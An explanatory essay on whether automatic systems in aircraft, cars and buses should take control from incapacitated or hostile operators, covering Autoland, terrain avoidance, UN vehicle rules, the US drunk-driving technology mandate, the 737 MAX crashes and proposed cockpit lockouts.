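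In another King Air emergency, in 2024, the pilot of a C90A died of a cardiac arrest in flight and a passenger landed the aircraft safely, according to Wilder's *NTSB: Passenger Safely Lands King Air C90A after Pilot's Cardiac Arrest* (2026). Autoland was designed for this kind of emergency, and it is still needed because few people who have never flown a twin-engine turboprop could expect to land one. Pressing a button would have been much easier for the passenger, but even the larger B200 did not get its first Autoland installations until 2025.

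### What stands between these systems and airliners

Many airliners can already land automatically, and crews usually use this ability in fog. But the crew still chooses the airport, prepares the aircraft and monitors the approach. The autopilot generally follows radio beams from equipment beside the runway, and only some runways have equipment precise enough for this. An airliner landing without its crew would therefore have fewer runways to choose from than a light aircraft using satellite navigation, and it would need a longer runway. It would also have to lower its landing gear and flaps at the right moments and deal with any faults on the way.

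The case for emergency autoland is also weaker on airliners, because a second pilot can normally land if the first collapses. If each pilot had an independent one-in-a-million chance of collapsing on a flight, both would collapse on one flight in a trillion. A machine that took over from a healthy crew even very rarely could then cause more crashes than it prevented.

But a single cause, such as a loss of cabin pressure or toxic fumes, can disable both pilots at once. An airliner would most need to land itself in these cases, but the aircraft may also be damaged. A fire, for example, could produce smoke and also destroy the autopilot's wiring. The King Air landed with a pressurisation fault, but developers would have to show that an airliner system works with a much wider range of failures.

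Regulators have certified Autoland for small aircraft partly because it acts when a crash is otherwise likely. LeClair and colleagues argue that automatic terrain avoidance deserves similar treatment, including less demanding requirements for backup equipment. They accept that such a system would have a small chance of causing a crash. *GCAS Introduction*, from the FAA VAIL Project, an open effort to develop the civil version, puts "Do No Harm" first, a demand the fighter designers also made. The argument for relaxed rules is strongest when the machine takes over from a lone, unconscious pilot, and weaker on an airliner with a healthy second pilot.

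Automatic terrain avoidance is likely to reach light aircraft first. LeClair and colleagues drew up a plan for certifying it in single-engine piston aircraft weighing up to 6,000 pounds, and they hope the plan will later help with airliners. An experimental version flew 53 times, for a total of 61.3 hours, with a commercially available autopilot. It avoided the ground in re-creations of real accidents and seldom intervened unnecessarily, but the tests exposed critical software deficiencies.

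Autopilots in civil aircraft generally stay below 2 g, so they cannot pull up as hard as a fighter's system can. The tests suggested that the civil version can compensate by checking several escape routes. It may be able to turn away from a mountain that it could not climb over, so it does not always have to intervene as early as a straight 2 g climb would require.

According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, engineers see no technical reason why airliners could not have such a system, but pilots insist on keeping final authority. LeClair and colleagues would preserve that authority by requiring a warning before the takeover and a way for the pilot to disconnect the system at once. A pilot who knew that the terrain data were wrong could then overrule the system.

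### Whether terrain avoidance could have saved Germanwings 9525

Automatic terrain avoidance could probably have begun to recover the Germanwings aircraft in time. In its last minutes the aircraft was flying at around 345 knots and descending at about 3,500 feet per minute, a path roughly six degrees below the horizontal. By the earlier formula, it would have descended about another 16 metres while levelling off in a 2 g pull.

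Climbing over the mountains would have taken longer. At 2 g, the aircraft would have needed about eight seconds and 1.4 kilometres to change from its descent to a 20-degree climb. The terrain warning began 25 seconds before impact, when the aircraft was about 4.4 kilometres away. If drag is ignored, it could have gained roughly 1,000 metres by slowing to 200 knots, even with its engines at idle. Whether the climb would have cleared the higher ground beyond depends on the exact terrain. A system that intervened earlier or could also turn the aircraft would have had a better chance.

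The co-pilot would then have got control back and could have descended again. The machine might have pulled the aircraft up each time until he disconnected the system. The design that LeClair and colleagues propose would have let him disconnect it at the first warning. The captain, still locked out, would have had a little more time to break down the door.

Autoland in its present form would not have stopped the co-pilot either. It starts by itself only when the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft, and the co-pilot had been adjusting the target speed. A button in the cabin would have let the captain start it from outside the cockpit, an option he did not have on the day, but the co-pilot could have cancelled it by pressing a button.

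The two systems would have had to work together to save the aircraft, with the co-pilot unable to cancel either. Terrain avoidance would have kept it off the mountains while Autoland took it to a runway. Even that combination would need to distinguish a normal landing from an attack on something near the runway, such as the terminal that prosecutors say the flydubai co-pilot meant to hit. Terrain avoidance has to relax its protection near airports to let aircraft land, and a hostile pilot could exploit that.

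## Cars and buses that stop when the driver does not respond

A car whose driver has collapsed can stop safely within a few hundred metres, whereas an aircraft needs a runway. But the car has very little time to begin, because with nobody steering it may leave its lane within two seconds. An airliner on autopilot can fly straight for hours with an unconscious pilot. Other drivers on the road also do not expect the car to stop. Designers of emergency stop systems therefore have to decide how long to wait for the driver to respond and where to leave the vehicle.

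### A bus that its passengers can stop

Some Japanese buses rely on people to notice that the driver is not responding. On a Hino bus that Bus News describes, the driver or a tour guide can press an emergency brake switch near the driver's seat. If neither of them can, passengers in the front row can press switches above their seats. A buzzer sounds, red lights in the switch come on, and the bus slows gradually to a halt.

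According to a Japan Bus Association poster, a passenger opens a cover behind the driver's seat and presses the switch, an alarm sounds, and about three seconds later the bus makes an emergency stop. That gives passengers time to grip a rail but not to find a seat, so the association asks them on the poster to hold on during ordinary travel too. At 50 km/h, the bus travels 42 metres before braking. If it then slows at a gentle 2 metres per second squared, it needs another 48 metres to stop, and the whole sequence takes about ten seconds.

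Passengers near the front can see that a driver has slumped over the wheel and press a switch to stop the bus, but a needless stop can injure people who are standing. A cover over the switch makes accidental presses less likely, and Japanese law forbids anyone to use the switch unless the driver cannot continue. The law may deter people from pressing it as a joke, but it does little to stop passengers who honestly misjudge the driver's condition.

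Drivers who feel ill can press the emergency stop switch themselves if they can still reach it. A switch that is easy to reach when sitting upright may be out of reach for someone bent double with chest pain. *A Study on Operation Method for Emergency Stop Switch* (Tanaka, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023) examined existing switches and looked for a way of operating them that would be easy for someone who had suddenly fallen ill. A follow-up, *Analysis on Operation Behavior for Emergency Stop Switch While Driver's Sudden Illness* (Kuniyuki, Tanaka and colleagues, 2024), used three-dimensional body tracking to analyse how people press the switch from the postures of a sick driver.

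Braking alone also doesn't keep a bus in its lane. If the driver has fallen against the steering wheel, the bus may hit something before it stops.

### How a car stops itself

Many car drivers travel alone, so the car itself has to detect when the driver stops responding. The United Nations vehicle regulations call the car's response a risk mitigation function. GlobalAutoRegs' *Description of Risk Mitigation Function (RMF)* gives a working definition of it as an emergency function that, when the driver becomes unresponsive, can steer for a limited time to bring the vehicle to a safe stop within a target area.

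The car warns the driver when it detects that they have stopped responding, for example because nobody is applying force to the steering wheel or a camera shows that their eyes are closed. If the driver still does nothing, the car waits at least five seconds after the warning, then switches on the hazard lights, slows down and stops. Some manufacturers' systems also unlock the doors and call the emergency services once the car is stationary, so that rescuers can find it and get in.

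At 100 km/h, a car travels 139 metres during the five-second wait. If it then slows at 3 metres per second squared, it takes another nine seconds and 129 metres to stop. The car therefore stops in about 14 seconds and 270 metres, much less time than any aircraft would need to land.

Somebody or something has to steer during those 14 seconds. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 85 centimetres to spare on each side. If it is pointing one degree off the direction of the road at 100 km/h, it drifts sideways by almost half a metre per second and crosses the line in less than two seconds. The five-second wait is therefore safe only if the car is already keeping itself in the lane. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2021), the function was proposed for drivers who become unresponsive while the car is steering automatically. A driver who collapses while steering by hand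 is in much greater danger, because a machine would have to start steering almost at once, before it could establish that the driver had failed.

### What the United Nations regulations permit

Regulation 79, which covers steering equipment, has included rules on risk mitigation since 2021. Carmakers were already selling risk mitigation systems, but could no longer get them approved under newer rules. Germany's expert told the UN working party on automated vehicles that regulators had been approving some of them as "corrective steering functions", a category not really intended for them. The working party concluded that removing the systems from the market would be a problem.

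Several countries had doubts about the replacement rules. The British expert was unsure how robust the interface with the driver would be, and the Swedish expert was still considering the effect on traffic safety. Germany could support letting a car stop in its lane, but worried that allowing automatic lane changes would set a precedent. It asked whether such lane changes were suitable for every type of vehicle and road, and how they would affect pedestrians. In June 2021 seven countries voted for the amendment, none voted against it, and 27 abstained.

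Regulators have since had to decide what counts as the start of an intervention. If a car begins to slow gently before its hazard lights come on, an inspector cannot easily tell whether the driver had the full five seconds. France raised the problem after finding such a case while checking vehicles already on the market. The manufacturers' association proposed treating the electronic signal that switches on the hazard lights as the start, and requiring the car to send it at least five seconds after the warning. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2026) records that the working party adopted an amended version of this proposal in September 2026, with a final vote due in March 2027.

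Cars that steer continuously under the driver's supervision increasingly fall under separate rules, set out in the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). The driver remains responsible for driving, and the car must check that the driver is paying attention. A British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025) aimed to prevent manufacturers from getting such steering approved under Regulation 79 without also meeting the requirements of Regulation 171.

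A third regulation, number 157, covers automated lane keeping, in which the car does the driving and must handle every situation, including its own failures. It applies on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original speed limit was 60 km/h, according to MarkLines, and a later amendment raised it to 130 km/h. When the car needs the driver to take over, it must normally wait at least ten seconds before it starts to stop by itself. The longer wait makes sense because the driver may not have been watching the road, and the car can keep driving in the meantime.

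The driver can override the system in all these cases. Regulation 79 requires that the driver be able to override steering assistance at any time by a deliberate action, and Regulation 157 also allows an override at any time. A driver who wakes up can therefore take back control, although one who has just fainted may not be fit to drive.

Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, gives car buyers some information about how well these systems work. Its protocol for assisted driving includes a test called "Unresponsive Driver Intervention" and another of what happens when the assistance itself fails. Ratings can encourage manufacturers to fit a system that the regulations permit but do not require.

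### Where the vehicle should stop

The simplest place to stop is in the lane, because the car only has to follow the lane markings and brake. This suits a slow street better than a motorway. At 100 km/h, a following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared, needs about 106 metres to stop. Hazard lights warn that driver earlier, but they don't help if a bend hides the stopped car. The collapsed driver also can't get out and stand behind the barrier, as people in a broken-down car can.

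Pulling over avoids most of the danger of stopping in a traffic lane, but the car has to move sideways to reach the roadside. It must check that the next lane is clear, that no cyclists or pedestrians are in the way, and that the shoulder is wide enough and empty. From the middle lane of a motorway, it may have to cross another lane first. A mistake can cause a crash that stopping in lane would have avoided.

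Japan's transport ministry has separate design guides for vehicles that slow down and stop, vehicles that pull over, and vehicles that pull over on local roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 79*. A separate guide for local roads makes sense because they have junctions, driveways and parked cars that motorways do not.

A sufficiently capable car could also drive on to a lay-by or even a hospital. This would avoid stopping in a tunnel or on a bridge, but the car would have to drive nearly as well as a driverless one. Driving on could also delay treatment. Someone in cardiac arrest needs resuscitation within minutes, and may die if the car avoids a collision but spends five minutes looking for the ideal place to stop. Because the car may not know what is wrong with the driver, it is usually better to stop at the first reasonably safe place.

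### How often drivers collapse

Medical emergencies cause a small share of crashes. The American National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey, which investigated crashes from 2005 to 2007, found that a driver's medical emergency had preceded about 1.3% of them. Preventing all of these crashes would have little effect on the total, and emergency stop systems would prevent only some of them, because many drivers who collapse are steering by hand and would leave the lane before a five-second warning ended.

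These systems can also help drivers who are asleep, which the 1.3% leaves out. For them the warning alone may be enough.

There is less evidence about how the systems have performed in service. When Norway asked about their risks in 2021, the manufacturers' association replied that no system was free of risk, but that it knew of no critical situation or crash caused by the systems and no police report suggesting such an event. The association has an interest in the answer, and police investigating a rear-end collision might not discover that the car in front had stopped by itself. The reply also does not establish how many collapsed drivers the systems had saved.

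### The American law on impaired drivers

Drunk drivers are a much larger problem than drivers who collapse. In the United States in 2023, 12,429 people died in crashes in which at least one driver was over the usual legal limit of 0.08 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood. That was about 30% of all road deaths, according to NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress by the American road safety regulator. In 2021 Congress ordered the agency to require technology in new cars that would stop drunk people from driving.

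Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act allows two methods, which a manufacturer can combine. The car can monitor the driver's performance for signs of possible impairment, or it can detect whether the driver's blood alcohol is at or above the limit. If it detects either, it must "prevent or limit" the vehicle's operation. The system must also work passively, without the driver having to do anything. The campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving stresses that this makes it different from a breath-test ignition interlock (MADD (2026)).

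The law gave NHTSA until November 2024 to issue a rule, with a possible extension of up to three years. The agency asked for public comments in January 2024 and received more than 3,000. Its February 2026 report gives no date for a rule, because the agency found no product on the market that could detect alcohol impairment both accurately and passively. A research programme that began in 2008 is developing breath and touch sensors. Some states are testing the breath sensors in their own vehicles, but the version they are testing requires the driver to breathe towards the sensor. Most driver-monitoring cameras look for drowsiness, inattention or sudden sickness instead of alcohol.

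NHTSA also needs a test that gives consistent results across manufacturers. Drunk volunteers are hard to use because people vary, so the agency has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath. The next step would be to test sensors in production cars, but no production car has them yet.

The hardest problem is the number of false alarms. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and the report cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. If each episode is one trip, about one trip in 1,800 involves an impaired driver. The table shows what would happen if a system were equally accurate with sober and impaired drivers.

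| Accuracy | Sober trips wrongly stopped per year | Impaired trips missed per year | Share of stops that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 227 million | 127,000 | 36% |
| 99.99% | 23 million | 12,700 | 85% |
| 99.999% | 2.3 million | 1,270 | 98% |

NHTSA expects "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year at 99.9% accuracy, well below the figure in the first row. This may be because an alcohol sensor would mostly misjudge people close to the limit, and most sober drivers have had nothing to drink. A camera that infers impairment from someone's eyes or steering lacks this advantage, because a tired or ill driver may look drunk. The agency knows of no technology claimed to come close to 99.9%.

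The system could still be worthwhile even with 227 million false alarms. NHTSA values the road deaths caused by alcohol at about $165 billion a year. If the technology prevented all of them, it would do more good than harm as long as the average wrongly stopped trip cost less than about $730. A taxi ride costs less than that, but someone unable to drive away from a wildfire could die. If the system prevented only half the deaths, the acceptable cost per trip would also halve.

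### The "kill switch" dispute

Opponents call the technology a kill switch. Representative Thomas Massie, who proposed an amendment to block money for the rule, argued that the technology could mistake safe drivers for impaired ones and disable their cars in dangerous conditions, according to CBT News. Other Republicans objected that a car would punish its driver without due process. The House rejected Massie's amendment in January 2026 by 268 votes to 164.

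Supporters reply mainly to a different fear, that the government could switch off people's cars remotely. MADD points out that the law does not authorise remote shutdown, location tracking, or access to driving data by the police or anyone else. This is a good answer to the claim about government control but a weaker one on privacy, because a law that does not authorise data collection does not necessarily forbid manufacturers to do it. MADD has offered to work with Congress on privacy. Its reply does not address Massie's point about false alarms, though a car that refuses to move because its sensor is wrong strands the driver just as a remote shutdown would.

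Opponents continued their efforts to repeal the section in 2026, with amendments proposed by Roy (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27*, and Burlison (2026), in *Amendment Offered by Mr. Burlison of Missouri*. In June the House Appropriations Committee backed an amendment that would deny money for the rule and provide only that the transport secretary "may study" the technology. The committee then passed the full funding bill by 34 votes to 27, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026). In July Representative Scott Perry was promoting a separate repeal bill on grounds of privacy and cost, according to Fox News' *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'* (2026).

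Rumours that every new car would have a kill switch in 2027 were wrong, as Consumer Reports explained in *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027*. By late October 2026, NHTSA had not issued or formally proposed a rule, according to *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), a column critical of the law. Even supporters expected no decision before 2027, and manufacturers would then have two to three years to install the technology (Carrier Management, 2026). Congress could still change the requirement through the large transport bill that a House committee passed in May. The committee's likely next chair, the Democrat Rick Larsen, does not plan to start that bill from scratch, according to *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026).

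The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, estimates that the law would save more than 10,000 lives a year when fully implemented. That is about 80% of the 2023 death toll, so the estimate depends on nearly every car having the technology and on the technology rarely failing. Cars stay on the road for many years, so the full benefit would come long after the first rule took effect. By 2030, the institute plans to add features that address impaired driving to the criteria for one of its top safety awards, which may persuade some manufacturers to act before the government does.

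### Refusing to start and stopping on the road

NHTSA expects that preventing a car from moving is likely to work well if the system detects alcohol before the trip begins. The car is already safely stopped, and the system has time to repeat the measurement, so a sober driver who gets a false reading might be delayed by only a minute.

However, a check when the car starts would not be enough. Blood alcohol keeps rising for a while after the last drink, so someone who drinks quickly and leaves at once may be under the limit when the car starts and over it a few miles later. A system that judges impairment from the driver's performance can only do so once the car is moving.

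NHTSA warns that stopping a car in its lane once it is on the road could have "significant unintended consequences". The emergency stop systems already on sale would not help much with drunk drivers, because they act when a driver stops responding, and a drunk driver is usually still steering and may resist the system taking control. Suppose a system with 99.9% accuracy detected every drunk driver on the road and stopped the car at every detection. It would make about 350 million stops a year, roughly two thirds of them with sober drivers, and prevent at most the roughly 11,700 deaths that alcohol causes on the road. If one stop in 30,000 killed somebody, the system would kill as many people as it saved.

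The law also allows a milder response, in which the car "limits" its operation instead of preventing it. A car could warn the driver, or keep its speed low while the driver looks for somewhere to stop. NHTSA is studying dashboard warnings for this purpose. They pose little risk to a sober driver, but they rely on the judgement of someone who has already decided to drive drunk.

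## Whether the human should be able to cancel a takeover

The aircraft on flydubai flight 1073 was a Boeing 737 MAX 8. Two others of the same model crashed in 2018 and 2019 because an automatic system kept forcing the nose down while healthy crews tried to counter it. The flydubai attack is a reason to let a machine overrule the operator, since a hostile operator will cancel a takeover if the system allows it. But the two crashes show the danger of a takeover that nobody can cancel, because an error in the machine may then kill everyone aboard with competent pilots unable to intervene.

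### The 737 MAX crashes

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled close to a stall. To make it handle like its predecessors, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. When this angle was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface on the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

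On Lion Air flight 610 of 29 October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down for up to nine seconds at a time. The captain could interrupt it with the trim switches on his control column, but it could start again five seconds after he released them. He countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea with 189 people aboard.

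Pulling back on the column could not save them. The column moves the elevators, which are smaller surfaces hinged to the stabiliser, and the elevators cannot counteract a stabiliser that has tilted far enough.

The crew could cancel MCAS for good with two cutout switches between the pilots' seats, which disconnect the motor that moves the stabiliser. The evening before, another crew had encountered the same fault on the same aircraft. With help from a third pilot travelling in the cockpit, they used the switches and flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so each crew had to work out from the symptoms what was wrong and which switches would stop it.

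Boeing had reminded airlines about the switches before Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off on 10 March 2019. The crew used them, but the aircraft was already flying fast with its stabiliser tilted nose-down, and the force of the air made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. They switched the electric trim back on, apparently to raise the nose, and MCAS pushed it down again. All 157 people aboard died, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

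The crashes only partly support letting pilots cancel, because these crews already had that authority and one of them used it correctly. The crashes also show that the authority does little to help a crew who don't know what the machine is doing, or who cancel it after it has put the aircraft beyond recovery.

*Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024) treats the two crashes as examples of a general danger, which is that an automatic system acts on its model of the world and cannot detect when that model is wrong. MCAS did what its designers intended for an aircraft about to stall, but neither aircraft was. The danger increases when the system also has a lot of power and gives people little sign of what it is doing. A lockout would have more power than MCAS, so by this argument it would need to be much less likely to be wrong.

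Boeing's corrected version compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too far, and it can never tilt the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract by pulling on the column. These changes deal with the error that caused the crashes, but the last one would not stop a hostile pilot, who could overcome the system in the same way.

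### Qantas 72 and brakes that come on for no reason

Sometimes a machine's error is over before anyone can cancel it. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when one of its three air-data units began sending false spikes in its angle-of-attack data. The flight control computers had a filter for such spikes, but it failed when two came 1.2 seconds apart. The computers pushed the nose down abruptly, and again a few minutes later. The captain pulled back on his sidestick, but at first this seemed to have no effect.

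People not wearing seat belts hit the ceiling. Nine of the twelve crew and at least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured. Everyone survived, because the false command was brief and the aircraft was seven miles up. Australian investigators found no other case in 28 million flight hours on aircraft with these computers.

Cars brake for no reason more often, though the published figures are mostly counts of complaints. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation after 354 owners complained in nine months that their Teslas braked unexpectedly at highway speed with driver assistance on. The investigation covered about 416,000 cars, so roughly one owner in 1,200 had complained. The true number affected must have been higher, because few people write to a regulator. By 2024, NHTSA had collected reports of 47 crashes in its inquiry into automatic emergency braking on nearly three million Hondas.

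Drivers can usually cancel mistaken automatic braking by pressing the accelerator, but not soon enough. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared loses 27 km/h in the 1.5 seconds a driver might take to respond. By then the car behind may have hit it. For interventions this short, limiting what the machine can do protects people better than a cancel button. A rule that NHTSA adopted in 2024 takes this approach. In its tests, a car drives over a steel plate or between parked cars and must not brake at more than a quarter of *g*. The tests cover only those two situations and do not measure how often a car brakes by mistake on real roads.

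### Limits that hold and limits that yield

Airliner manufacturers have faced a version of this dilemma since the 1980s, because protection limits also have to be either hard or soft. Airbus chose hard limits for the A320. In normal operation, the aircraft's computers will not let the pilot raise the nose more than 30 degrees, lower it more than 15 or bank more than 67, according to the Chinese columnist 槽边往事 (2026), in *让 AI 开飞机如何* ("How about letting AI fly the plane"). If the pilot pulls the sidestick fully back, the computers hold the aircraft short of a stall.

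Airbus argues that limits pilots cannot override give them more freedom, because they can turn or climb as hard as the aircraft allows without having to judge how close they are to losing control. The ditching of US Airways flight 1549 in the Hudson River in 2009 supports this argument. Both engines had failed, and the captain could pull the sidestick fully back just above the water without risk of stalling.

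The Qantas flight is the obvious case against hard limits, since the protection caused the dive. The crew of a Lufthansa A321 struggled for longer in November 2014, after two angle-of-attack sensors froze in the climb and the computers lowered the nose to prevent a stall that was not happening. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet while the crew held the sidestick back. They recovered full control by switching off part of the air-data equipment, which put the computers into a mode without the hard stall limit.

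An Airbus crew can therefore cancel the hard limits, though not with the sidestick. Doing so may have saved the Lufthansa passengers. A hostile pilot who knew the aircraft could also cancel them, so Airbus's hard limits protect much less against deliberate harm than against mistakes.

Boeing chose soft limits for the 777. If the pilot banks beyond 35 degrees, for example, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can push harder and keep turning. Defenders of this approach cite a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell into a near-vertical dive over the Pacific in 1985. The crew recovered at about 10,000 feet by pulling an estimated 5.5 g, more than twice what Boeing had designed the aircraft to withstand. A limit of 2.5 g would have roughly tripled the height they needed to recover. Airbus replied that its computers would have prevented the fall, which is probably right for an aircraft whose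 sensors are working.

The crash of American Airlines flight 587 illustrates the case against soft limits, although the aircraft, an Airbus A300, was an older design without such limits on its rudder. In November 2001 its first officer reacted to another aircraft's wake by pressing the rudder pedals hard to one side and then the other. The tail fin broke off, and 265 people died. Stiffer pedals might have warned him, but he evidently thought he was saving the aircraft, and a pilot who thinks that may push through any resistance. A soft limit gives way to any pilot who is determined enough, and a hostile pilot is at least as determined as one who is right to override it.

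A crew has also used extreme manoeuvres to defeat a hijacking. In 1994 an off-duty FedEx flight engineer attacked the crew of a cargo DC-10 with hammers, intending to crash it into the company's headquarters. The badly injured crew rolled and dived the aircraft to keep him off his feet, and eventually landed it. They would have lost their best defence if a machine had kept the aircraft level and they had been unable to cancel it.

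### Whether people and machines can both have high control

Shneiderman treats automation and human control as separate scales, so more automation does not have to mean less control. He argues that a good design can score high on both. A phone camera, for instance, sets the focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer decides what to photograph and when.

This works when the person and the machine control different things. Under positive train control, for example, the driver chooses the speed and the machine enforces the limit. It also works when the machine does what the person would want, as when Auto-GCAS pulls a confused pilot's fighter away from the ground. But the Germanwings co-pilot was deliberately descending into a mountain. A useful machine would have had to make the aircraft climb, and he and the machine could not both control its height. Shneiderman's argument reduces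 the number of cases in which designers must choose between the person and the machine, but it doesn't tell them which to choose in this one.

The demand for human override has the same gap. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* offers fourteen principles, including that technology should "defer to people" and be no more assertive than it needs to be. The principles come from a review of 120 articles and two rounds of comments from practitioners, eight in the first and thirteen in the second, who tried them out on existing designs. This is reasonable support for using them with people who want the work to succeed. But the framework treats human and machine as members of a team, which doesn't fit a pilot who is trying to kill the passengers.

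### Three proposals for a lockout

Interest in locking pilots' controls grew after the attacks of 11 September 2001. That month, President George W. Bush promised to look at technology that would let air traffic controllers take over an airliner in distress and land it by remote control. Boeing and a group of European companies later worked on onboard systems that would fly the aircraft.

| Proposal | What starts the takeover | Who can end it |
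|---|---|---|
| Boeing's uninterruptible autopilot | A pilot, a sensor on board or a command from the ground | Nobody aboard |
| European SAFEE project | A threat assessment on board | Nobody aboard, once the aircraft is flying itself to an airport |
| Control from the ground | A controller | The controller |

In 2006 Boeing received a patent for a system that, once active, would disable the cockpit controls, fly to a suitable airport and land. It would draw its power from a circuit that nobody on board could switch off. There is no good evidence that any airliner has carried it, although some writers have blamed it for the disappearance of Malaysia Airlines flight 370.

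In the patent, Boeing suggests that a sensor could start the takeover when somebody hits the cockpit door hard enough, as a hijacker might. On the Germanwings flight, the captain began striking the door violently 96 seconds before the impact. The sensor would have locked out the co-pilot, perhaps in time to prevent the crash, even though there was no hijacker. But on another flight, a drunk passenger kicking the door could lock out two healthy pilots over an ocean, and they would have no way to correct the mistake.

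SAFEE (Security of Aircraft in the Future European Environment) ran from 2004 to 2008 with a budget of about €36 million. Its researchers studied cameras and microphones that would look for threatening behaviour in the cabin, and a computer that would combine these signs with other evidence. One function would steer the aircraft away from obstacles, and another would fly it to an airport if hijackers reached the controls. The system would make its decisions on board, so losing contact with the ground would not disable it. But it would rely on software to judge people's intentions, which is much harder than predicting a collision.

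Control from the ground avoids that problem by giving the decision to a person, but that person needs a reliable radio link. Through a geostationary satellite, a controller would wait about half a second to see the result of each command. That delay rules out flying by hand from the ground in turbulence, though a controller could still send the autopilot a new altitude. The aircraft would also need a rule for what to do if the link failed. If control returned to the cockpit, a hostile pilot could regain it by disabling the antenna. If the aircraft instead kept flying itself, the system would work like Boeing's.

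All three proposals give attackers a new target. Someone who could fake commands from the ground would not need to board an aircraft or get a job as a pilot, and might take over many aircraft at once. Encryption makes this harder, but the people who hold the keys can also turn hostile. Interference with satellite navigation is already common enough that false position signals have set off terrain warnings on airliners at cruising height. A crew can ignore a warning that makes no sense at 35,000 feet, but under a lockout the machine itself would have to detect that the position was false.

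### How reliable a lockout would have to be

The seven deliberate or possibly deliberate airline crashes on BEA's list killed 573 people in 35 years, while the MAX crashes killed 346 in less than five months. A lockout on every airliner would therefore have to be extremely reliable just to avoid doing more harm than good.

Suppose that hostile pilots still crash one airliner every five years, and that a lockout would stop all of them. The world's airlines make roughly 35 million flights a year, averaging about two hours, so such a crash happens about once in

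5 × 35 million × 2 = 350 million flight hours.

A lockout that stops pilots from cancelling a takeover would increase deaths if it caused a fatal crash more often than about once in 330 million flight hours. The strictest certification standard for airliners allows a catastrophic failure about once in a billion hours. A lockout that met this standard would cause about one crash for every three it prevented. The fault on the Qantas A330 appeared once in 28 million hours, about twelve times the break-even rate for fatal crashes.

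No test programme could demonstrate such a low rate. Establishing it with 95% confidence would take about a billion hours without a fatal error, equivalent to fifteen years of flying by all the world's airlines combined. Engineers instead analyse how each part might fail and what the consequences would be. Boeing's analysis of MCAS assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and correct it within seconds. With a lockout, pilots could not intervene, so the analysis would have to show that the system was safe without the assumption that makes most automation look safe.

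The comparison is less discouraging for a system that pilots can cancel, because a healthy crew can correct many of the system's errors. A cancellable takeover is also enough when the pilot is unconscious, since the pilot won't cancel it. A lockout adds risk, and it helps only when someone is conscious and would wrongly cancel the takeover.

### The debate after Germanwings and flydubai

Three weeks after the Germanwings crash, Klaus-Dieter Scheurle, the head of Germany's air traffic control company, DFS, called for technology that would let someone on the ground take command of an airliner in an emergency and land it. The German pilots' union, Vereinigung Cockpit, doubted that this would make flying safer. The disagreement is partly about whom to trust, because ground control would protect passengers from a pilot like the Germanwings co-pilot but make them depend on an operator on the ground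 who would not die if the aircraft crashed.

Regulators did not adopt Scheurle's idea, which runs counter to their rules. American and European certification standards both require every airliner to give each pilot a quick way to disconnect the autopilot. Airbus has worked on the less contentious problem of incapacitated pilots, and in 2023 it announced tests on an A350 of a system that could choose an airport, divert there and land.

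After the flydubai attack, most public proposals concerned people and procedures. Eyal Hulata, Israel's former national security adviser, predicted heavier screening of crews in an interview for *In-flight attack on FlyDubai pilot puts aviation security measures under fresh scrutiny* (Metz, Yamat and Marcelo, 2026). The British pilot Alastair Rosenschein wanted airlines and countries to share information about pilots, and wanted the axe removed from the cockpit, according to KSL's *Alleged Flydubai hijacking attempt exposes worrying gaps in aviation security*. The International Civil Aviation Organization replied only that it continuously reviews its standards.

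In *The Flydubai attack reveals the threat from within that airlines must confront*, the security specialist Macmillan (2026) pointed out that cockpit security treats everyone inside the cockpit as a defender. He called for better vetting, support for pilots with mental health problems and a way for the right people to enter the cockpit during an attack. He did not propose a machine, but his criticism applies to Boeing's patent, which relies on the pilots to press the button.

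Ryanair's Michael O'Leary said of a "mad person in a cockpit" that "it's very difficult to legislate for it", and Lufthansa's Carsten Spohr said there was no absolute safety, according to Payne and Plucinska (2026), in *Airline chiefs say can’t fully guard against rogue pilots after flydubai attack*. Both remarks are true of screening, but a technical barrier might still reduce the risk that screening leaves.

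The columnist 槽边往事, who used to work in civil aviation, proposed software that would monitor the aircraft's heading, height and attitude, block dangerous manoeuvres, and if necessary take over completely and divert to an airport. The main evidence offered is that Airbus computers already block some of a pilot's commands. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a machine must never overrule a pilot, but the Germanwings aircraft was an Airbus and stayed within its limits throughout its descent. The columnist concedes that the limits depend on working sensors and that the flydubai aircraft was a Boeing, but does not discuss what MCAS did to two other aircraft of that model.

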